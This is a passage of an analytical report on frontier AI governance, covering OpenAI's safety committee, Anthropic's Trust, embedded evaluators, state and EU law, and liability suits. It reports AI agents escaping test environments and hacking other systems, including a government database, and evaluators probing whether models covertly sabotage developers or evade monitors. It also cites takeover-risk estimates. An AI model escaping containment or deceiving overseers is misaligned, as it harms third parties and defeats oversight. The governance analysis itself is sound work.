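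The Foundation appears able to fix this. Under the California agreement, OpenAI must provide the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. So OpenAI's refusal to pay would not fully explain a lack of analysts on the committee. Either the Foundation's directors have not asked for them, or OpenAI has provided them without saying so.

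Not For Private Gain also judged OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule, citing the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. This charge is weaker, because a company can suffer a serious accident even if its directors considered only the mission, particularly if they did not know about the danger. It is not publicly known whether the committee had heard about OpenAI's earlier containment failures. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation.

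### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported the appointment. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, working on how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and later founded the Alignment Research Center. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

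The appointment gave the Foundation a second director who does not sit on the company's board. OpenAI Report Card, a critics' website, accepted that this met the requirement in the California agreement about six weeks before the deadline, but called the change the bare minimum, since nine of the eleven directors still serve on both boards. Kolter and Christiano would need four of those nine to join them for a majority. They have more influence on the committee than on the board. If the committee's other members have stayed, it now has five members, and Kolter and Christiano need only one more vote.

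Christiano has technical knowledge that part-time directors often lack, but he does not solve the staffing problem. He is also a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he has recused himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

Christiano has not softened his views to join the OpenAI board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stressed that these were subjective estimates. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in November he gave a figure of about 10% for an AI takeover the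 following year. He said of AI laboratories' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now".

A company that appoints such a critic to its safety committee accepts some risk that he will oppose its plans. But Christiano has only one vote, and the work he wants stopped is research. Under the agreements, the committee's strongest measure is halting a release, so it may be unable to stop that research even if every member agrees with him. He also wrote that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but the committee's proceedings are confidential and give outsiders little they can verify.

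### Anthropic's Trust and the founders' share

Anthropic takes a different approach, giving outsiders power over who sits on the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, divides the votes among several classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
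| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| A | Public and other ordinary shareholders | One vote a share on general matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | No vote, except where the law requires one |

The special shares held by the Trust, the founders and the employees carry no economic rights, though founders and employees can also own ordinary stock. The filing was preliminary, and Anthropic planned to issue the founders' share just before completing the sale.

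Suppose the board had seven seats and the Trust filled four of them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved a model's release, but the Trust's four directors object. Under ordinary Delaware rules, those four could use their majority to instruct Amodei to wait or, if he refused, replace him. The founders could not use their 50.1% to vote the four out, because it does not apply to votes on the Trust's directors.

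If the four side with Amodei and only the trustees object, the trustees can remove the directors and elect others, who would then have to act. That could take longer than a launch. The Trust has a direct say over a risk report only when a marginal risk argument plays a major role in the decision. OpenAI's committee can halt one model's release without dismissing anyone, which makes its power easier to use.

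The founders would hold 50.1% of the vote on general matters, so ordinary shareholders could not overrule them even if they all voted together. This protects the founders equally from investors who want faster launches and those who want slower ones. It also gives executives an unusual amount of power over their own supervision. Amodei is a director and co-owns, with his co-founders, the company that will hold the founders' share. His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, chairs the board. Altman sits on both of OpenAI's boards, but the Foundation's board chooses all the company's directors.

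| | OpenAI | Anthropic, under the October filing |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop one release | The Safety and Security Committee | A majority of the board |
| Who chooses the company's directors | The Foundation's board | The Trust chooses the majority; the founders can decide the rest |
| Who could weaken that check | The Foundation's board, after notifying the attorneys general | The Trust, by replacing its directors; on Mowshowitz's reading, founders and employees acting together |

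In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders would largely run Anthropic indefinitely and could overrule the Trust with the employees' support. The Trust would run the company once enough founders had left. He also thought the Trust looked like a good governance body rather than one devoted to AI safety. Its trustees might be excellent at choosing directors but have little to contribute when judging whether a particular test result is alarming.

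If Mowshowitz is right about the employees, Anthropic has given them a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff used in 2023, when they had to threaten to resign to reverse their board's decision. Anthropic's employees could keep their jobs and help the founders overrule the Trust with a vote. That makes a walkout less likely to destroy the company, but it also means trustees who want to stop a popular chief executive must persuade his employees.

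## The view that outsiders should check the decision by law

OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's Trust can restrain only their own companies. If either company held a model back for a month, its rivals could sign up its customers in the meantime. Supporters of legal checks start from this weakness, because a statute can make every developer wait at once.

Larkfield, the invented company, stood to lose $20 million in profit by waiting two weeks to repair its model. Suppose $19 million of that would come from customers lost to four rivals that launch in the meantime. If a law required all five companies to spend two more weeks on testing, Larkfield would not lose those customers, and waiting would cost it only $1 million. That is less than the $2 million it expects to pay in damages if it launches now, so even a director who considers only shareholders would be content to wait.

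The leaders of these companies describe the same problem. In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Altman agreed. But according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the leaders of the largest developers also said that none of them could slow down alone.

A second argument would apply even to a company with no rivals. Executives who have spent years and billions of dollars on a model may honestly read an ambiguous test result more favourably than an outsider would. Other industries don't leave that judgement to the manufacturer alone, and the results have been bad when they came close to doing so. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, for which the regulator left safety checks to Boeing. Two crashes of the plane killed 346 people.

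### Three questions and a tested stop

The most developed recent proposal is *Who Can Say No?*, which Rosenbacke and colleagues published in October 2026. They define control as the ability of identifiable people to notice a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, and stop or limit the action while doing so can still change the result. Those people must also answer for failing to act. A working off switch is not enough if nobody has the authority, information and time to use it.

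The authors want every developer to answer three questions in public:

1. Which people in the organisation have the power to refuse, and who is answerable if it goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders review the decision, and what power do they have if they object?
3. What happens once AI systems produce new ones too quickly for people to check?

An answer must include a named person, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has never stopped anything can say so and still pass. The authors care more about how many decisions changed after someone challenged them than about the number of stops, since frequent stops can result from either alert supervisors or careless earlier work.

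OpenAI could answer the first question fairly well. Its safety committee has a named chair and powers confirmed in October 2025, and the company can cite two formal requests for delay. The second question is harder for every developer. Rosenbacke and colleagues found no laboratory that had described who outside the company could stop anything.

For the third question, they propose that companies publish two figures for each new generation of model. One is the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The other is the time an independent team with full access needs to complete a review whose scope the team set in advance. If Larkfield built a model every four months and each review took six months, it would have built six models after two years but reviewed only three. They call this backlog "review debt". They don't treat the ratio of the two figures as a measure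 of safety, because a review's length doesn't show how good it is. They want the company to commit in advance to the checks it will finish before taking the next step.

Their programme has three stages. Publication comes first because one company can do it alone without slowing down or revealing anything about its models' abilities. Next, a contract would give an outside supervisor the authority to stop large training runs, releases of highly capable models, and agents operating outside a closed test environment. All participating companies would pay for the supervisor through a common fund. The stops on training and release would take effect only after enough companies had signed, so the first to sign would not be at a disadvantage. Law comes last, and is necessary because a company facing a stop on years of work could leave the contract or move the work to another country.

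The first stage is the weak point, because a step that requires so little of a company may also change little. The authors expect many fluent answers that nobody can check, and they worry that investors will take the exercise as a sign that someone has dealt with the problem. They cite the New York clearing house, whose member banks supervised one another before statute took over, as a precedent for starting with a contract. AI has not followed that order, since California and the European Union (EU) passed laws before any developer had given an outsider a contractual right to stop it.

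Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing such decisions. The proposal is untested, and the authors accept that the theories they draw on do not show it will work.

### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

Developers have so far given outsiders access voluntarily. Until recently, testers often received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a model could sabotage its successor inside the company long before launch. A tester who sees only the model also cannot tell whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff use it.

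On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic gave access first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace, but Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

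Anthropic soon used that right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and tell readers whether a finding depended heavily on what was missing. Readers therefore know METR's conclusions but have to trust much of its reasoning.

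OpenAI's programme is narrower. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company named four organisations that would work with it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give more detail on two of the assignments.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would be able to detect it | Six people for four months |
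| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; will also publish findings |

Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo researcher over lunch that a monitor was switched off for a week. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but it may not request redactions just because a finding is unflattering.

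According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. An employee who wants to raise a concern without her managers' knowledge is unlikely to use such a channel. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages.

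OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no settled standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. A pilot is a reasonable way to begin, and OpenAI ran this one voluntarily. But the pilot does not match Altman's promise, as Mowshowitz argues, though he praises the choice of assessors. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's view that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it.

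Even full access would not give assessors the power to stop a training run. An assessor who found halfway through a run that a model was dangerous could warn the company and later publish a report, but the run would continue unless the company chose to halt it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for security flaws, which attackers could exploit, but it also means the public may learn of a danger only after the decision it should have influenced.

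Anthropic has compared its plan to bank supervision. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that a bank supervisor does not depend on one bank for its pay, can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. On their reading, Anthropic's plan has none of these features.

### What California, New York and the EU require of leadership

California's Senate Bill 53 largely holds developers to their own promises. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish how they assess catastrophic risk and how they review their safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. They must also describe the internal governance they use to make sure staff follow these processes.

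The act does not specify who makes the decision. Anthropic's arrangement with two executives, OpenAI's with a chief executive and a board committee, and a required vote of the full board could all satisfy it. But it does require a large developer to give employees who work on severe risks an anonymous reporting channel, and to share their reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The developer does not have to share a report with an officer or director who is accused of wrongdoing in it.

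New York's legislature originally went further. In June 2025 it passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the text much closer to California's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

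The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. Companies can show compliance by following a code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Meta declined to sign in 2025, but the act still applies to it.

The code's eighth commitment comes closest to specifying who should do what. A company is presumed to comply if a board committee or another independent body oversees severe risks, while the executives in charge of research and products manage the risks their work creates. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, must support and monitor them, and must not also run research or product development. Someone such as the head of internal audit gives the board assurance that the system works. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

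This separation matters for OpenAI, which in July 2026 merged safety with research under one executive. If that person also held the monitoring role, OpenAI would lose the presumption and would have to show that it met the commitment some other way. The public version of its *Frontier Governance Framework* does not show whether that person holds the role. It assigns legal responsibility to OpenAI's American and Irish companies without naming an executive.

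| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
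| Power to take a model off the market | None in the act | None in the act | Yes, within the EU |

The penalties differ greatly for a large company. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $40 billion. At that rate, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes, and three per cent of its annual revenue would be $1.2 billion. The publicity from a Californian fine might still hurt a company that size, but the payment alone would not be a reason to delay a major launch.

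### Whether OpenAI's binding framework is weaker than its voluntary one

A law that punishes a company for breaking its own policy gives the company a reason to promise less. The campaign Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI has promised less in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 if it breaches this framework. The campaign calls the framework a "watered-down version" of the voluntary *Preparedness Framework* and lists four commitments that it weakens or omits. The two texts mostly support the charge, though they differ in other ways that the campaign does not mention.

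| | Voluntary *Preparedness Framework* | Binding *Frontier Governance Framework* |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches the highest danger level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No explicit duty to halt; no release if the residual risk is unacceptable |
| Models used only inside the company | Covers significant new agents, and Critical models during development | Covers some cases, where a model might evade oversight |
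| Outside testing | OpenAI will arrange it if it judges deeper testing warranted and good testing is available | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain" outside input |
| Safety Advisory Group | Approves threat models, judges thresholds and safeguards | Makes recommendations, can propose changes |
| Definition of severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in one incident |

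The most important difference is that the binding framework omits the voluntary one's instruction to stop development, even though its top tier for cyberattacks and biological weapons closely matches the voluntary framework's Critical level. OpenAI writes that it may approve a model for continued development where the residual risk is acceptable. This implies that it might refuse approval in other cases, but a prosecutor would find that implication much harder to enforce than an explicit rule.

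OpenAI's framework also differs from SB 53 on internal models, which may cause the company trouble. SB 53 requires large developers to address catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI mentions only the risk of circumvention when it describes its framework's internal scope. The framework's wording does not clearly cover cases where an employee misuses a model inside the company but the model does not evade anyone's control.

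Not For Private Gain overstates the difference on outside testing, since the voluntary framework already left the choice to OpenAI. The EU code is a better comparison. It requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a new model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find suitable evaluators despite a proper search. "May solicit" is plainly looser than that requirement. However, the published document is only a summary for EU purposes, and the full version may contain a firmer commitment.

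The binding framework is broader than the voluntary one in some respects. It covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which OpenAI had removed from the voluntary framework, and it sets a far lower threshold for severe harm. The company must also assess the framework at least once a year and publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days.

The voluntary framework is also partly subject to the law. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If OpenAI told the public that it had halted a model under the *Preparedness Framework* when it had not, California's attorney general could have a case. But OpenAI could avoid the problem by changing the framework first.

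### The EU's new powers and the bills in Congress

Of the three jurisdictions, only the EU lets officials take a model off the market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model itself or through independent experts, and require the provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model within the EU.

The Commission may soon use some of these powers. Reuters reported on 4 December 2026, citing Bloomberg, that it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, according to The Next Web, the Commission had reportedly asked the two companies how they contained and tested their models.

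The investigations would test how far the law reaches, because the Commission's clearest power is over models on the European market and these incidents happened during testing. The AI Act exempts research and development carried out before a model goes on the market, and The Next Web reported that some lawyers thought the exemption covered these tests. The code, however, expects signatories to manage severe risks throughout a model's life. If the lawyers are right, the EU can withdraw a finished product but has much less power over testing, when the damage occurred.

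The US Congress has not passed a comparable law, but Anthropic proposed one in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It would require frontier developers to publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of them. Governments and industry would set standards for evaluators and make sure they had funding and access. Anthropic's rivals would then have to do what Anthropic already does voluntarily.

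The bill Anthropic circulated privately was received worse. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026, and The Next Web reported that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would not have required evaluators to hold a licence. The government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which would be hard to do with preliminary test results like those that led OpenAI to slow Astra. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. In November, Amodei set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

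An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would bar developers from deploying an advanced model without taking part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy. The penalty for violations would be at least $1 million a day. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill in September 2025. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

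The choice between these approaches may matter more than the size of the fines. If the government has to prove danger before it can stop a release, a regulator without enough evidence must allow the release. If the company has to complete a review before it can launch, the same lack of evidence prevents the launch.

### Expertise, capture and paperwork

Critics doubt that officials can understand the evidence. Developers change their tests so often that Anthropic stopped specifying them in advance, and a legislature would take far longer to adapt. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's sentient tree, who needs a full day to say hello. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

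This is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute. It is a weaker argument against making a company wait until qualified people finish a review, because a legislator can impose that rule without understanding the tests. Insiders also overestimate what they know. OpenAI's staff underestimated the model that broke out of their test environment in July.

However, some of the harm from waiting for reviewers falls on the public. Amodei, who wants a slower pace, has written that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A rule that held back every model until every question was answered could delay medicines, and people could die as a result. Any mandatory review therefore needs a deadline and a way to appeal, which Rosenbacke and colleagues leave to the later stages of their programme.

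Capture is harder to prevent because evaluators depend on developers for access, and sometimes for future work. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, so a report that frightened those businesses could hurt its sales. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's position at OpenAI looks much like ordinary contract work. He also notes that Goodfire reportedly turned down an acquisition by OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

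Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. It wants evaluators to hold no equity in the companies they examine. A pooled fund would go further, since no single developer could punish an evaluator by withholding its fee. The industry as a whole could still press for lenient evaluators, and experts would still move between evaluators and developers. Government supervisors can be timid too. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over it, but never used the strongest before the bank collapsed in 2023.

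The complaint about paperwork applies most to California's law, SB 53. Compliance teams can write policies, file summaries and update reports without changing any decision, and the largest companies can most easily afford to employ them. The documents still have some value, because employees and journalists can compare what a company promised with what it does. But a developer could set a lenient threshold, follow it, report on time, and still release a model that helps someone commit mass murder. The developer might have complied fully with SB 53, and the victims' families would have to bring their own lawsuit.

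## The view that lawsuits and insurance should discipline companies

Supporters of liability argue that if the families could have sued Larkfield, the invented company, and recovered the full cost of the harm, Larkfield would have anticipated this and fixed its model before launching. Launching would have exposed its shareholders to an expected loss of $50 million, instead of the $2 million they faced when Larkfield paid for only a fraction of the harm. Waiting two weeks would have cost them $20 million, so a director who cared only about profit would have waited.

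Each rival would face the same calculation, so nobody would have to persuade them all to slow down together. A legislature wouldn't have to choose the tests either. The company knows its model best and could pick the cheapest way to make it safer. It would also have a reason to look for dangers that no official had thought of.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, made the fullest case for this approach in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Tort law lets people seek compensation for wrongs such as careless injury. Weil treats catastrophic risk as an external cost, because a developer collects the revenue from a model while strangers bear much of the danger. Making the developer pay damages shifts that cost back to it.

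Insurance makes a company pay for risk before a launch, while a court may not award damages until years afterward. A chief executive can also explain away a warning from her own safety staff more easily than a premium she has to pay. An insurer that would have to pay for a poisoning would want to know how Larkfield's nine test failures were distributed, and it could charge less once engineers had fixed the trick behind seven of them. Since the 1860s, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company has sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insures.

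### What a claimant must prove about a safety decision

Negligence is the ordinary rule for accidents. The families would have to show that Larkfield owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the harm. Courts often judge reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent. Waiting would have cost Larkfield and the public $30 million and, if the repair worked, prevented $50 million of expected damage, so the launch was careless by that test. But if Larkfield had wrongly estimated the expected damage at $5 million in its papers, the families would need the testers' notes to prove that the company should have known the estimate was too low.

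OpenAI is fighting a negligence claim over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

Under strict product liability, the families would have to prove that the model's design or warnings were defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless in designing the model. In California, once claimants show that a design caused an injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The 17.5% failure rate would then count against Larkfield even if the chief executive had never seen it.

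A third rule covers abnormally dangerous activities. A company that blasts rock with dynamite pays for a neighbour's cracked wall however careful it was. If courts treated frontier models this way, a developer would be liable for the harm its model caused even if the decision to launch was reasonable. Weil favours this rule because he thinks courts applying negligence would probably ask whether a company took the usual precautions, not whether it should have built or released the model at all. Those precautions may be inadequate for a system that nobody knows how to control.

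| Rule | What the families must prove about the launch | Larkfield's likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A reasonable company would have waited | The evidence suggested a low risk |
| Product liability | The model's design or warnings were defective | The model is a service, or its benefits outweigh its risks |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | Releasing such a model is abnormally dangerous | Releasing software is nothing like blasting |

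The families must prove causation under every rule. Larkfield can use the marginal risk argument as a defence and argue that the poisoner would have got the same help from one of its four rivals. If a court accepts that, it will have to accept it from the rivals too, and none of the five companies will pay.

European law is becoming clearer on whether software counts as a product. A revised EU directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software, including AI systems, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill in September 2025 that would treat AI systems as products, but for now the courts have to decide whether they are.

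### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information about methods. According to their complaint, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but the company did not intervene.

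The Raines brought seven claims. Two are for strict product liability, one over ChatGPT's design and the other over its warnings, and two allege negligence on the same grounds. The other three are a claim under California's unfair competition law, a wrongful death claim, and a survival action, which lets them pursue the claims Adam would have had. Besides damages, they want a court to order age checks, parental controls, an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm, and regular audits by an independent monitor.

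The case against Altman concerns a safety decision. The Raines allege that he brought forward the launch of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to beat a Google announcement, and that this squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. They say he overruled safety staff who asked for more time. In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had also deliberately weakened its rules for conversations about suicide.

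OpenAI denied liability the following month. It argued that Adam had broken its terms of use and got around its safeguards, that he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The Raines therefore have to prove that longer testing would have changed the model and that the change would have saved their son.

The case is now one of many against OpenAI. Tech Justice Law, which represents the Raines alongside another firm, had already filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California when it brought four more in October 2026, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The courts have brought many of the suits together in a single proceeding, and Judge Ethan Schulman was coordinating 33 of them by 1 December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit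 Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

The central dispute in these suits is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would defeat the strict product liability claims but not the negligence claims. The families reply that the company's design choices, such as favouring emotional intimacy over safety, are defects. Press accounts of the proceeding mention no verdict or settlement for the Raines.

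The suit may already have affected OpenAI, which introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines filed it. Public anger over Adam's death could have led to the same change without a lawsuit. Either way, the controls came after his death, though liability is supposed to make companies act before anyone dies.

### The suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, the nonprofits Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, seeking preventive orders rather than damages. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want the judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than the best systems they had on the day of filing. They also want a separate order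 to stop AI systems from conducting or directing research into more capable ones on their own.

The plaintiffs rely on California's unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. A claimant can use it to enforce other laws, by showing that a company broke one of them in the course of business. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

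- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- trying to build artificial general intelligence or something smarter still
- deploying powerful models that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying models that break into other people's computers
- deploying models that their developers may be unable to contain

They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health or to the use of property. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also quotes the executives' own warnings about catastrophe at length.

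No defendant had filed a response by 13 November, but one likely defence is that the groups lack standing, the right to bring the case. Under the unfair competition law, a private claimant must have lost money or property. The groups say they diverted resources from other planned work to deal with the threat. The California Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss in 2023 in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc*, where Justice Evans held that an organisation can sue if it spends money responding to a practice that threatens its mission. The mission must be genuine and predate the dispute. Money spent on the lawsuit itself does not count, according to the passage quoted by the law firm GMSR. The nonprofits therefore have a plausible claim to standing, though the companies can dispute what the groups spent and why.

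The companies will also dispute that they have broken any law. Hacking is a crime, but computer crime laws generally require intent or knowledge, and a developer can reply that its agent acted against the developer's wishes. No statute prohibits the development of artificial general intelligence. To challenge that development, the plaintiffs rely largely on public nuisance law and the general ban on unfair practices, and judges may be reluctant to extend either to a whole field of research. The companies can add that California's legislature considered catastrophic risk when it passed Senate Bill 53 and chose reporting duties over a ban.

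The requested injunction may be the hardest part of the lawsuit to defend. A judge who accepted every allegation about the hacking could instead order the companies to keep their test agents off the internet, which would restrict harmless work much less. An order against "more capable" models would require the court to decide how to measure capability and to police that measurement for years, and it would not bind developers outside the case. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, considers the evidence of danger much stronger than the argument for this particular injunction. That seems right, because an injunction this broad would move the safety decision from the company to a judge who has no testers, while damages would leave it with the company and change what it costs.

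Two lawsuits brought by states seek narrower orders. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and in September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, seeking financial penalties and an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human values.

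After Florida's request, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards. OpenAI's largest planned run had already been on hold in August, so the statement does not show that the request caused the pause.

Companies can also be sued for stopping. Bot Mutiny notes a separate suit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of an illegal agreement to slow AI development. If both cases succeeded, each developer would have to stop without coordinating with the others.

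### Why a company's assets limit what liability can do

Suppose a company's model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $2 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $2 billion a year. If the company is worth $200 billion, it can pay at most that much, so it expects to pay only 0.1% of $200 billion, or $0.2 billion a year, a tenth of the expected harm.

A safeguard that removed the danger for $1 billion a year would therefore be worth the money to the public but not to the company. The company would also have little financial reason to reduce the damage from a catastrophe unless it could get it below $200 billion, because any larger amount would bankrupt it just the same. In the most extreme case, liability could not be enforced because nobody would be alive to sue.

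Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability works best when the company knows more about the danger than a regulator does. It works poorly when the company cannot pay for the full harm or is likely to escape a lawsuit. All three conditions apply to frontier AI, so economic theory alone does not settle the dispute.

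The case for liability is stronger for harms that a company can afford. A company can pay damages for one death, a compromised database or even a billion-dollar cyberattack, and some of the precautions against these, such as better containment of test agents, would also help to prevent a catastrophe. But a precaution that is useful only against the worst case, such as stronger protection for a model that could help to start a pandemic, may never save the company as much as it costs.

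### What insurers will and won't cover

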